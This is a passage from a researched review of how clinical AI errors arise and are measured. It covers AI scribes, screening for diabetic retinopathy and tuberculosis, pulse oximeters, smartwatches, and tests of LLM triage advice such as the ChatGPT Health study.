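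The nurses did not assign those labels at random, and patients may have told the doctor what they told the nurse, so the label may not be the cause. But the simulator trial found an effect in the same direction, so there is reasonable support for anchoring by a colleague's label, though the size of the effect clearly varies with the task. None of the three studies used a letter drafted by AI. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis, and a clinic could easily set up its drafting software to put the findings first.

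### Errors copied through the record

Unlike an anchored doctor, software that reads only the record can't look at the patient, and a wrong entry may pass through several notes before anyone compares it with the patient again.

Chains of errors like this occurred before AI. In *A String of Mistakes*, Woolf, Kuzel and colleagues (2004) analysed 75 error reports from 18 US family doctors and found that 77% described one error leading to another. In one case, a practice attached another patient's laboratory report to a letter about cholesterol. The doctor did not check the name, so the patient received the wrong result and treatment started late. Miscommunication made up 80% of the errors that began a chain, but most of the final errors were in treatment, so counting only the final errors would have missed how most chains began. The doctors chose which errors to report, so the percentages don't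 describe family practice in general.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are a new source of errors in the record. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should track these errors after the clinician signs the note. Another doctor may copy the note, a referral may summarise it, and other AI tools may use it as input. If the scribe leaves out the patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that anyone discussed it. Sorin and Klang present an argument and a research plan but no original measurements.

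Other researchers have measured how errors pass through some of the individual steps. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) recorded acted consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note and the other carried 12. Mistakes in translating the patient's words got through most often, with one scribe repeating 8 of the 10 and the other repeating all 10. In one scene the patient said that he didn't hear well and had ringing in one ear. The interpreter left out the poor hearing, and one scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", a false statement that would have given the next doctor a reason not to test his hearing. The scribes also corrected some mistakes. When the interpreter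 left out a child's wheezing, one scribe recovered it from the original Spanish. The researchers tested the scribes in August 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

Errors can next enter when AI summarizes a long record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of their patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, and the inaccuracies physicians found were more often missing or confusing information than invented information. However, one summary described a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe", an error that could change the urgency of a referral if it were repeated in the letter.

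Software used later in the referral can't be relied on to correct an earlier error. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* cites tests in which leading LLMs accepted false medical claims and elaborated on them when the claims were phrased in confident clinical language, as signed notes are.

There is evidence that scribes pass on spoken errors, that summaries drop or distort facts, and that LLMs can build on false text. Sorin and Klang call for evidence on the whole path, from a wrong entry through a referral to a harmed patient. Multiplying the rates for the separate steps would not provide it, because the rates come from different settings and each reader along the way might notice the error.

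### Misses that nobody counts

In the worked example, the hospital examines 721 people and can tell the programme how many of them were healthy. Nobody examines the 8,600 people whom the AI cleared, so the programme has no record that the AI missed 50 of them.

A school screening programme in Uganda shows how screening can seem to miss fewer cases than it does when few of the cleared patients are rechecked. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how nurses used handheld ultrasound, without AI, to look for rheumatic heart disease, which is damage to the heart valves after an infection. The researchers arranged a full examination for all 522 children the nurses had flagged and for 3,301 of the 10,658 they had cleared. Among the children examined, the nurses appeared to have found 80.3% of the cases,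 but the unexamined children had to include more missed cases. The researchers could correct for this only because they had rechecked some of the cleared children, and the corrected sensitivity was 60.0%, with a plausible range of 47% to 74%.

Such checks are expensive because misses are rare among cleared people. In the worked example, about one in 170 cleared people has the disease, so an expert who re-examined 500 of them at random would expect to find three. That is too few to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80% with much confidence. Many programmes and studies skip these checks. Chen and colleagues point out that the estimates of missed tuberculosis in the Philippine project are uncertain because most people whom the software cleared never had a laboratory test. Even in breast screening, where national cancer registries can reveal later diagnoses, only seven of 13 studies had linked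 the women whom screening cleared to a registry, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

Undetected misses can also make the next version of the software worse. Developers who retrain a model on the programme's records often label anyone without a test result as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examined this practice in theory and in experiments. If doctors test one group of patients less often than another at the same risk, a larger share of that group's sick patients will be labelled healthy in the training data. In the example, the retraining data would label 50 diseased eyes as normal, and a village where few people can afford the trip to hospital would contribute more than its share of these wrong labels.

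Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated how this could develop. They trained a model on intensive-care records to predict death within 48 hours, then updated it every year on labels that its own earlier errors had corrupted. The model got worse, while its performance on the corrupted labels could look stable or improve. The simulated errors were false alarms that changed the outcome, as when a wrong prediction of death leads doctors to stop treatment and the patient dies, but the same mathematics applies to misses. Most runs assumed the worst case, in which every such error changed a label. A silent-mode study could not detect the effect, because the model isn't yet influencing care.

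Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated a milder effect for a system in actual use. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* examines CHARTwatch, which warns staff at a Toronto hospital when a patient is likely to deteriorate. If an alert leads to treatment and the patient recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record, which biases retraining. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often this might happen, then used those rates to simulate retraining. Each retraining changed the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, by less than 2%, but the losses added up over successive rounds. Leaving out patients who had an alert and then did well may reduce the bias. The evidence that retraining does harm therefore comes from simulations, one of which used rates from a working ward, while the Ugandan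 study measured the hidden misses directly.

### When a later level catches the error

Later levels of care often correct earlier mistakes. At a Swiss hospital, the emergency department's diagnosis differed from the one at discharge in 10.1% of 515 patients, according to *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*. In *From armed-conflict to care*, a cancer centre in Jordan changed the referral diagnosis of 33 of 169 children from Gaza, some of whom turned out not to have cancer. Doctors evidently don't always accept a wrong diagnosis made earlier, but these figures leave out patients who never reached the hospital because of an error.

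An AI error can be harmless if another test finds what the AI missed. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, reviewed the mistakes of a program designed to clear normal bowel biopsies without a pathologist. The program wrongly cleared at least one slide in 7.9% of 2,080 patients. In 88.4% of the 129 cases that the team could fully assess, the mistake would have done no harm. Often another biopsy from the same patient showed the disease, and in many other cases the missed finding was a polyp that needed no further action. When the team asked what would have happened if each missed slide had been the patient's only one, the share with some harm rose to 57.1%, though most of that harm was minimal. One missed slide contained a cancer, and the team judged that this mistake would have caused major harm.

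The extra biopsies protected patients, even though the same program read them, because they provided new tissue. Mrs Banda's clinic has no equivalent check if it takes one photograph of each eye and sends her home.

A less accurate first step can be better if the next one is easier to reach. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity and specificity of only 80%, but a doctor can do the second check in the same clinic, and 90% of flagged patients stay for it. Then 342 of the 500 people with the disease reach treatment, compared with 220 in the original example. Han and colleagues make the same point about autism, where a tool of modest accuracy could do a lot of good if it safely directs families to services they now can't reach. However, the clinic's doctor would have to examine 2,070 people, almost three times as many as the hospital saw in the original example.

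The second check still examines only people whom the first has flagged, so it can correct over-referral but not under-referral. The weaker AI misses 100 people, twice as many as before, and they usually won't have another chance of being detected until the next round of screening. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how fast the disease progresses and why the AI missed them. In Uganda the missed cases were mostly at an early stage and none was advanced, so a later screening might still find them in time. A second screening with the same software should find about 80 of the 100 if the cause was chance, such as a badly lit photograph, but it will clear all 100 again if the software can't recognise that kind of lesion at all.

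## Accuracy studies of sensors and screening models in the field

The worked examples so far assumed that the AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. To measure the real figures, researchers give the same patients both the test they are evaluating (the index test) and a more trusted one (the reference standard), and count how often the two agree. Enough studies of retinal screening have been done in ordinary clinics to show how much the measured figures depend on the patients, the photographs and the rules for counting.

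### How an accuracy study works

In the Danish general practices, the index test was the software's reading of a photograph that staff took through an undilated pupil. About six weeks later, an eye clinic took new photographs through dilated pupils, and two ophthalmologists graded them to provide the reference standard. A separate set of photographs can reveal disease that the first set didn't show.

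Many studies use a weaker standard. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a phone-based camera with built-in AI in the outpatient department of a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. Their human graders graded the same photographs as the software, so neither could find disease that the camera had failed to capture. An eye examination later found referable disease in a patient whose photographs had been unreadable, but the published accuracy figures exclude that patient.

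Experts also disagree with each other. The two Danish ophthalmologists disagreed about whether there was any retinopathy in about 5% of images, and Krogh and colleagues excluded those images. They were probably hard for the software too, so excluding them may have made it look more accurate than it is.

A threshold that misses less disease also produces more extra referrals, so sensitivity means little without the specificity at the same threshold. Some products return only a category, while others return a score for which a clinic can set its own cut-off. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared one product of each kind in Germany.

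The mix of mild and severe cases (the patient spectrum) changes a system's measured accuracy even when the software and threshold stay the same. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. One of them, MONA, flagged 79.9% of cases in which mild retinopathy came with damage at the macula, the centre of the retina, and about 98% of more advanced cases. The milder group made up 76% of all referable cases, and MONA's overall sensitivity was 84.2%. At a hospital where that group made up half of referable cases, its sensitivity would be about 89%.

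Specificity varies in the same way. MONA flagged 4.3% of visits with no retinopathy and 44.1% of those with retinopathy too mild to refer, so it will over-refer more often in a clinic where mild disease is common. The calculations in the previous section, like any that use the same sensitivity and specificity for different places, are therefore approximations.

When disease is rare, chance can also distort estimates of sensitivity. Sam and colleagues planned for 139 people with referable disease but found only 11, because most of the outpatients didn't have diabetes. The software flagged 10 of the 11, a sensitivity of 90.9%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 58.7%.

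### From the laboratory to the clinic

Screening software can perform worse in community clinics than at the developers' test sites because the clinics often have less experienced photographers and older patients with small pupils and cloudy lenses.

The sensitivity of software from the Indian company Remidio has varied between studies. The software found every case of referable disease in two Indian community studies that Sam and colleagues cite, though one of them had only about 15 cases. Its sensitivity was 87.0% in London and between 77.5% and 80.4% in Dominica. The studies used different software versions, cameras and grading rules, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the patients. But a clinic that bought the software because of the Indian results could miss about a fifth of its cases.

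Other products have also done worse in ordinary clinics than their reputations suggest. In *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening*, Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 96.1% among 863 people in Australian general practices and diabetes clinics. In live use at an Indian community health centre, the software in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* detected 78.9% of referable retinopathy, with a specificity of 98.1%, but only 26.5% of macular swelling.

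### Expected misses and referrals per 1,000 people

Pooled results look much better. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening* (Chen, Chan and Chan, 2026) combined 28 studies and estimated AI's sensitivity and specificity for referable disease at 96.2% each. Screening in which human graders read the photographs remotely had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 87.2%.

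Despite the title, the review did not measure accuracy separately in each type of clinic. It applied the same pooled accuracy to three assumed levels of disease, meant to represent population screening, a moderate-risk clinic and a high-risk referral clinic. For every 1,000 people screened, the pooled figures give these results:

| Share with referable disease | Missed by AI | Referred by AI (healthy) | Missed by human graders | Referred by human graders (healthy) |
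|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 84 (36) | 6 | 166 (122) |
| 15% | 6 | 177 (32) | 17 | 242 (109) |
| 30% | 11 | 315 (27) | 34 | 355 (90) |

"Healthy" here means free of referable disease. Chen and colleagues write that human grading produces slightly fewer unnecessary referrals in some scenarios, but their figures imply that it produces more in all three.

The evidence that AI outperforms human graders is weak. The AI and human-graded studies mostly examined different patients, as the review acknowledges, and the human-graded group included only six studies. One of the six dates from 2002, and another is listed as a test of "automated algorithms", so its inclusion in that group is odd.

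The AI figures also look optimistic. Every study in the pool for referable disease had a sensitivity between 95.0% and 97.4%, whereas eight products tested on the same London patients ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The pool omits the Australian, Dominican and Indian clinic studies, which found sensitivities of about 80% and were all published before the review's last search. For planning a new programme, the table is better read as showing a good outcome than the expected one.

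### Four systems on the same Tanzanian photographs

Comparing products across separate studies mixes up differences in software with differences in patients. A head-to-head study avoids this by giving every product the same photographs. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes the first such study of commercial systems in an African population. The researchers used 2,068 photographs of 689 people from a regional screening programme in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Trained graders from the English screening programme supplied the reference standard. None of the developers had used these photographs to build their software.

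The last two columns of the table apply each system's results to 1,000 people of whom 15% have referable disease.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed per 1,000 | Healthy people referred per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI/Remidio | 93.7% | 70.3% | 9 | 252 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 12 | 230 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 16 | 197 |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 24 | 179 |

Remidio would find 15 more people with referable disease than Ophtai and refer 73 more healthy people. The better choice depends on how many appointments the hospital has. But all four systems would refer at least five times as many healthy people as expected from the pooled figures at the same level of disease.

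The conversion to 1,000 people is rough because 379 of the 689 people in the study (55%) had referable disease, far more than most screening programmes would see. The healthy people in an ordinary clinic might also be easier to identify as healthy.

The systems did better on the most dangerous disease. Three systems found all 93 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form with new blood vessels that Mrs Banda has, and SELENA+ missed one. With 93 cases, a system that missed none could still have a true miss rate of up to about 4%. Results were similar in London, where each of the eight systems flagged at least 95.8% of proliferative cases. Among 18,887 London visits by people with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed between five and 24 who needed an urgent referral. Most of the London misses were milder cases with damage at the macula, which may still need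 treatment, but usually less urgently.

Three of the four companies also took part in the London study, where they ranked differently. Ophtai was the most sensitive of the three in London at 89.8%, followed by Remidio at 87.0% and MONA at 84.2%, but it came last in Tanzania. There, Ophtai missed about 61 of the 379 patients and Remidio about 24, a difference too large to put down to chance. The cameras and patients differed between the two studies, and the product versions and thresholds may have too. Whatever the reason, a ranking from one country is a poor guide to which product will do best in another.

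Both studies also depended on the companies' consent. The Tanzanian team identified 26 systems but included only four, partly because some developers refused or did not reply. In London, eight of 25 invited companies took part. Companies that expect a bad result have a reason to decline, so the published figures may be better than those for the market as a whole.

The Tanzanian programme chose its software for its ability to work offline and keep patient data in the country, rather than for its accuracy. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* (2025), rural hospitals have poor internet access, and Tanzanian law requires patient data to stay in the country unless there is a formal agreement. The team chose SELENA+, which met both conditions and already had published results from Zambia. It does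 not detect glaucoma, which a human grader might notice.

### Photographs that nobody can read

A retinal photograph can be too dark or blurred to grade, often because of a cataract or a small pupil. The rate of unreadable photographs varies widely. It was 0.2% of images in *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*. The Hospitalist reported on a study in which it was 42.5% in primary care, where medical assistants took the photographs, and 14.5% in specialty clinics with a trained photographer. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for community screening.

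Part of the variation in rejection rates comes from the software. In a Finnish study included in Chen and colleagues' review, researchers ran 21 algorithms on images from the same 156 patients, and the share rejected ranged from none to 28.2%. At 45 Indian sites, the software in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* could not grade 20.9% of images for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for human graders.

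The rate of unreadable results also depends on whether a study counts images, eyes or people. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 12.2% of participants in Dominica had unreadable images of at least one eye and 8.8% had unreadable images of both. Sam and colleagues report that 26.7% of their images were unreadable, and that 159 people, or 11.7% of their final group, had no readable eye. But they had already removed 232 people whose eyes they couldn't photograph adequately, mostly because of dense cataract. Together, the two groups make up about a quarter of the adults enrolled. Sam and colleagues state that their accuracy figures exclude these people and do not describe the whole screening pathway.

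The people left out are often the ones the programme most needs to examine. In the Liberian study's final group, 35% of those with known diabetes had no readable image of either eye, compared with about 10% of the rest.

How a screening programme handles unreadable photographs can matter more than the accuracy of the software. Suppose an AI with the pooled accuracy of 96.2% screens 1,000 people, of whom 150 have referable disease. Photographs of 200 people are unreadable, and disease is equally common in this group and the rest. A study that excludes these 200 people will still report a sensitivity of 96.2%. But if the clinic sends them home, the programme finds only 115 of the 150 people with disease, or 77%. If the clinic refers them all, the programme finds about 145, but the hospital also receives 196 people without referable disease, instead of the 32 in the earlier table.

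Researchers who publish results both with and without poor-quality images show how much excluding those images changes sensitivity. When the Tanzanian team excluded photographs that human graders couldn't read, sensitivity rose from 83.9–93.7% to 91.2–96.6%. In the Danish practices, excluding poor images raised sensitivity from 73.7% to 80.0%.

Referring people with unreadable photographs works only if the software detects that a photograph is unreadable. In London, human graders could not grade the photographs from about 5,600 visits. The published totals imply that a system called EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits for a human to check, while MONA flagged only about 36% and cleared the rest. At the Indian community health centre, the software rejected only four of the 50 eyes that human graders found unreadable. A low rate of images rejected as unreadable may reflect good photography,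 or it may mean that the software is grading images it should reject.

Evidence is mixed on whether people with unreadable photographs are more likely to have serious disease, and it covers only those who were examined later. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 3,567 people had unreadable photographs at their first screening. At the next, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% still had unreadable photographs. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* followed up 799 patients in a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. All had a full eye examination after their photographs proved unreadable, and sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients. Most people with unreadable photographs therefore probably don't need treatment, but a clinic can't tell which ones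 do without another photograph or an examination.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Rudnicka and colleagues checked whether their eight systems worked equally well across ethnic groups, partly because pulse oximeters were known not to. They found little difference between groups in how well the systems detected advanced retinopathy.

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the pulsing blood absorbs. Manufacturers convert this measurement into a percentage using data from volunteers. In the past, few of these volunteers had dark skin. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light and can make the reading too high.

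In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with oxygen saturation measured in blood samples from hospital patients. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which many clinicians would find acceptable, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The study used recorded race rather than measured skin colour, and its patients were sicker than most people in a community clinic, so the size of the gap may differ there.

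An oximeter that reads too high can cause a clinic to miss an emergency. Suppose a clinic refers anyone with a reading below 92%. If its oximeter reads three points too high, a patient whose true saturation is 90% gets a reading of 93% and is sent home. An AI model that uses the reading has the same wrong input. Comparing patients with their own baseline, as MedRLM does, would cancel out a constant error, but the error tends to grow as oxygen falls, when the reading matters most. The clinic could raise its cut-off for everyone, but this would increase over-referral. A safer rule is to act on breathlessness or other signs of serious illness even when the reading is normal.

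### Alerts from watches

Many smartwatches use a light sensor to time the pulse and warn of possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Movement and harmless extra beats can also make a pulse look irregular. Because most wearers are at low risk, even a small error rate can produce many false alarms.

Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, followed 419,297 people who wore an Apple Watch, of whom 0.52% received an alert. Of the 450 who then wore and returned a patch that recorded the heart's electrical activity, 34% had atrial fibrillation on the recording. Some of the other 66% may also have had it when the watch alerted them, because the condition comes and goes and the patch arrived some days later. When the watch issued another alert while the person was wearing the patch,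 the patch showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. The researchers didn't send patches to people without an alert, so the study could not measure the watch's sensitivity. One normal heart tracing after an alert does not rule out the condition, so a clinic may need to record for longer before deciding on a referral.

High blood pressure is harder to detect from the wrist, because a watch without a cuff has to infer it from the shape of the pulse. Apple's 2025 validation of its hypertension alert found a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. Among 1,000 people of whom 300 have undiagnosed high blood pressure, the watch would alert 124 of the 300 and miss the other 176. It would also alert 54 of the 700 without the condition. An alert is a good reason to measure blood pressure with a cuff, but nobody should skip the measurement because the watch gave no alert.

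### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis screening software gives each chest X-ray a score for how strongly the image suggests the disease. The screening programme picks a threshold, and people whose X-rays score above it have a laboratory test of their sputum. The score is not the probability of tuberculosis, and a score of 0.5 means different things in different products, or even in different versions of the same product.

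Scars from an earlier tuberculosis infection can look like active disease on a chest X-ray, so a threshold that works among young adults may send too many older people for tests. In people with advanced HIV, tuberculosis can be hard to see on an X-ray, so the same threshold may miss more cases. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*, tested five products on 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five did worse in older people and in those who had previously had tuberculosis. When the researchers set each product to find 90% of cases, only two reached the 70% specificity that WHO asks of such a test.

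In the Philippine project described earlier, a higher threshold would have more than doubled the estimated share of missed cases. To choose a threshold sensibly, a programme needs laboratory tests for a sample of its own patients, including some with low scores. Without these results, it can't tell how many cases it misses, even though it can count the tests it saves. It should repeat this sampling when it changes the software version or moves to a different population.

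### A second scan to cut over-referral

A programme can also reduce over-referral by giving flagged patients another test before deciding whether to send them to hospital. The Hong Kong software for OCT scans, described earlier, does this for swelling at the centre of the retina.

*An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that the software had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 90.7% in the silent-mode phase, from February 2020 to July 2023. This phase took place at a tertiary hospital, so it provides little evidence of how well staff in a village clinic would take the scans.

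The scan appears more useful as a second test, after a photograph has raised suspicion, because a larger share of its alarms would then be correct. CUHK estimates that about 7% of people with diabetes have the swelling. If a programme scanned 1,000 people with diabetes, the silent-mode figures imply that the software would give 69 correct alarms and 86 false ones. If it instead scanned 1,000 people whose photographs had already raised suspicion, about 300 would have the swelling, and the software would give about 296 correct alarms and 65 false ones.

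The randomised trial measured over-referral as a share of the people referred, which was 69.1% under usual care and 24.1% with the software. The more common false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease who are referred, which was 100% under usual care and 13.5% with the software. A programme comparing its own results with the trial's needs to use the same definition.

The trial was designed only to show that over-referrals, as a share of referrals, were no more than 20 percentage points higher than under usual care. They were 45 points lower. HealthDay (2026) notes that several of the researchers had ties to industry and two held related patents, so it would be worthwhile for an independent team to repeat the trial. One of the researchers hopes the software will shorten waits by six months to a year, but the reported results cover referrals and diagnoses, not waiting times.

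### After the result

The study in Monrovia referred 739 people to the eye centre, although the AI flagged only 14 for retinopathy and its specificity of 99.7% suggested that it would add little to a hospital's workload. The reasons for referral included unreadable photographs and other eye problems. Only 218 people attended. Nobody could have predicted the number of referrals or the attendance from the accuracy figures. Attendance may depend on how soon patients hear the result. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, found higher uptake after AI grading than after human grading, and think instant results are the most likely reason.

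Accuracy studies also leave out what staff do with a result. In the Tanzanian programme, the photographer now has to explain the result to the patient on the spot. If the photographer plays down a correct positive result, the clinic never sends the referral, or the hospital's laser is broken when the patient arrives, an accuracy study still counts the result as correct. To learn whether screening with AI saves sight, researchers have to follow patients through treatment and compare them with similar people who were screened without AI.

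## Tests of AI triage and referral advice on written cases

Researchers usually test LLM advisers on written cases. Accuracy studies are better suited to classifiers, which have only a few possible answers. A case may be a vignette (a short description of an invented patient) or come from a real patient's record. The model advises how urgently the patient needs care, and at which level or from which specialty, and the researchers compare its advice with a reference answer. They can give the same case to ten models, or change one word and see whether the advice changes, without putting anyone at risk.

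### Who decides the right answer

No laboratory test shows how urgent a case was, so somebody has to judge the urgency. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had three doctors revise ten scenarios until all three agreed on the right level of care. This gives each scenario a clear reference answer, but it excludes the borderline cases on which doctors disagree, and clinics see many such cases.

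Agreement between physicians can also be less independent than it looks. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.90 between the three physicians who set the reference answers. All three co-wrote the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled.

When a test uses real records, the reference answer is often the triage nurse's decision at the time. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million US emergency visits in which staff mistriaged about 33% of the most urgent cases. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be given too low a priority. A model tested against those decisions would score higher for repeating the nurses' mistakes than for correcting them. Researchers can check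 a sample of the decisions. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, for example, compared nurses' and physicians' ratings of 50 cases and found high agreement.

The mix of cases also affects the score. Six LLMs averaged 89.11% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, where 25 of the 50 cases were emergencies. A program that sent everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that test, but it would score 1% in a clinic where one patient in a hundred is an emergency.

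### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that gives health guidance to the public, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it between 9 and 11 January, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient repeated someone else's false reassurance or false alarm, and whether cost, transport or work made it hard to get care. This produced 60 cases in 16 variants each, or 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to answer with one of four letters. A meant that the patient could stay at home and watch their symptoms, B that an appointment in the next few weeks was soon enough, C that they needed a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D that they should leave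 for the emergency department immediately.

Half of the cases had a single right answer. On these, the chatbot did well in the middle of the scale (93.0% of B cases and 76.9% of C cases correct) but badly at the ends (35.2% of A cases and 48.4% of D cases). In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it under-triaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It told 64.8% of A patients to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

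The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from only two invented patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot told the patient with ketoacidosis to go to hospital in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it didn't. In an extra test on four textbook emergencies (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta), it recommended the emergency department all 128 times. Combining the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%. Neither figure is a rate for emergencies in general, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose to write.

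The chatbot's explanations are more informative than the percentage. In the asthma case, it identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of respiratory failure, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the case included laboratory results. Some of those results were normal, and the chatbot's explanations described them as reassuring. When given only the symptoms, it chose the emergency department every time. Extra findings improved overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, but a few normal results can evidently lead a model to discount an abnormal one.

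False reassurance or alarm from a friend or relative also affected the advice. In cases with two acceptable answers, it raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%, although 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but its data could not rule out a difference of up to 14 percentage points in under-triage between Black and white patients.

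ChatGPT Health can also display a banner with the number of a crisis line. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 cases that described suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had a specific method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms and in none when the case also included normal laboratory results. This is a clear defect because those results have no bearing on the suicide risk, and it is harder to attribute to the choice of emergencies or the four-letter scale.

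### How the form of the answer changes the result

A journal reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) pointed out in the review file that the main emergencies covered only two conditions, and that the 16 variants mostly produced the same answer, so the chatbot had not really faced 960 separate tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was a "misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real use. According to Medical Economics, the company mainly argues that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test prompt had told the chatbot to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients would supply less complete information, so the results are unlikely to be better in practice.

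Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this dispute in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic variant of all 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's style. They asked for either a multiple-choice letter or a free-text reply, and two LLMs then converted the free-text replies to letters.

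| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | All cases correct | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the patient-style wording, every free-text reply that counted as a missed emergency was scored C. Typical advice to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The four-letter scale has no option for such conditional advice. A physician reviewed two of the replies to these emergencies and judged both appropriate.

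The opposite effect can also occur. In a separate experiment with an asthma case the researchers devised, three of five models each chose the emergency department in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when they could reply freely.

The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their work does not show that it triages safely. Results were also poor in every format for the asthma case that gave only symptoms. On the original prompt, the six models chose D in 4 of 12 runs. The study's physician doubted that this patient needed the emergency department, so part of the disagreement is between doctors.

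A clinic should treat the prompt as part of any system it buys, because earlier test results may no longer apply if the supplier rewrites the prompt. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% in a single run when the prompt included instructions to reason like a frontline clinician, compared with 74.2–86.7% in the formats without them.

A model's stated confidence gives a nurse little help in deciding which answers to check for mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their answers.

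### When people do the asking

Bean and colleagues tested chatbots in conversation with people who were only imagining an illness. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios. Participants chose one of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

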